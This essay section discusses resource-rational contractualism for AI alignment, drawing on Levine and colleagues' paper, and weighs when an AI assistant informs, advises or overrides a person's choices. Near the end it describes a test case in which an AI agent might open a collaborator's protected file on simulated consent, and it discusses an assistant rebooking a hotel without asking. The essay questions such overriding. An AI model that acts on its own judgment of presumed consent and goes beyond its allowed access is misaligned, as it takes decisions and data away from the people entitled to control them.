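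Other rules work only because people don't reconsider them. A woman who never answers work email after eight in the evening will occasionally miss a message that deserved a reply. Her AI assistant could judge each message with almost no effort from her. But if it interrupted her whenever a reply seemed slightly better than silence, she would spend the evening deciding about email, which is what the rule was meant to prevent. She might gladly let it interrupt her only for emergencies.

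Still, old habits don't automatically deserve protection. Kanwal and Tran point out that the psychological processes that strengthen commitments also lead people to persist with failing projects because they have already invested in them. And someone who always buys the same washing powder to avoid comparing prices may happily switch if an assistant finds a cheaper one. The habit's claim to respect depends on whether she would still want to keep it once it no longer saved her effort. We can't tell that from the habit's history, including the fact that she has kept it so far, because until now it has also saved her effort.

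### Shortcuts for machines

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems are also short of time, money, computation and information about what people want. When an assistant disagrees with a person, it is therefore usually comparing her approximation with its own, not with the textbook optimum. The assistant's approximation may be much better, but more computation doesn't guarantee that.

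Levine and colleagues are mainly concerned with decisions that affect several people. They start from *contractualism*, the view that people with different aims should live by arrangements they would agree to under fair conditions. Negotiating every decision would take far too long, so people use cheaper substitutes. They may follow a rule, ask what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or imagine what the people affected would say. Levine and colleagues want AI systems to choose among such methods according to the stakes and the effort involved. In their formula, a system picks the method $m$ that achieves

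$$\max_{m}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Big]$$

where $x_m$ is the arrangement that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it compared with not cooperating, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone.

Suppose a rule would bring two neighbours gains of 2 and 3, while a simulated negotiation would find an arrangement with gains of 3 and 4. Multiplying each pair of gains gives the rule a score of 6 and the simulation a score of 12. Subtracting 1 for the effort of applying the rule and 8 for the effort of the simulation leaves 5 and 4, so the rule is better. If every gain doubles and the effort stays the same, the final scores are 23 and 40, so the simulation is better. A machine would therefore have good reason to keep some simple rules, but it would abandon them at lower stakes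 than a person who found the simulation harder.

Levine and colleagues tested this with four language models on 240 cases an AI agent might face. In half of them, following a common rule gave the right answer, and in the other half, breaking it would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow rules wrote short answers and often failed the harder cases. Models that simulated a negotiation were nearly always right but wrote the most. Models that first decided which method to use wrote an intermediate amount and were usually right. But the researchers wrote the cases themselves and defined the right answer as the one a negotiation would ideally reach. The experiment therefore shows that models can adjust their effort to the problem, but it doesn't show that simulated negotiation finds what people would actually accept.

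### Informing, advising and overriding

Levine and colleagues also think that AI could take people beyond the compromises that their limits have forced on them. Their example is a town that bans noise after ten at night. On New Year's Eve, every neighbour of a noisy party has been invited and has agreed to it. A police officer who doesn't know this would reasonably stop the party, while a system that had this information and could take the ban's purpose into account could justify an exception. The system's main advantage here is information, which it could pass on to the officer so that she could check it and decide for herself.

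Most of the arguments for correcting people support this kind of informing, but justifying anything more takes further argument. An assistant needs only the facts about the $100 room to tell the hotel guest about it. To recommend the room, it has to judge how she would weigh an extra mile against the lower price. To rebook without asking, it has to be confident enough in that judgement to act on it alone, and confident that she wouldn't mind losing the decision. She may have a reason to stay that the assistant doesn't know about, such as sharing a taxi with a colleague at the first hotel.

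Ideal-advisor theories also leave open whether others may interfere with a person's choice for that person's own good. If Railton is right, clear fluids are better for Lonnie than milk, but it doesn't follow that a passer-by may take the milk out of his hand. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose views Infante and colleagues discuss, similarly accepts purified preferences as a way for economists to measure welfare but has serious reservations about nudging people to satisfy them. Someone could accept the whole resource-rational account of human error and still think that people should make their own decisions.

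The gap is widest when nobody can ask the person. In one of Levine and colleagues' test cases, an AI agent needs a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator who can't be reached. The agent can only simulate her consent, whereas the party's neighbours had actually given theirs. If its model of her leaves out the reason she protected the file, the simulation may show her agreeing to something she would have refused.
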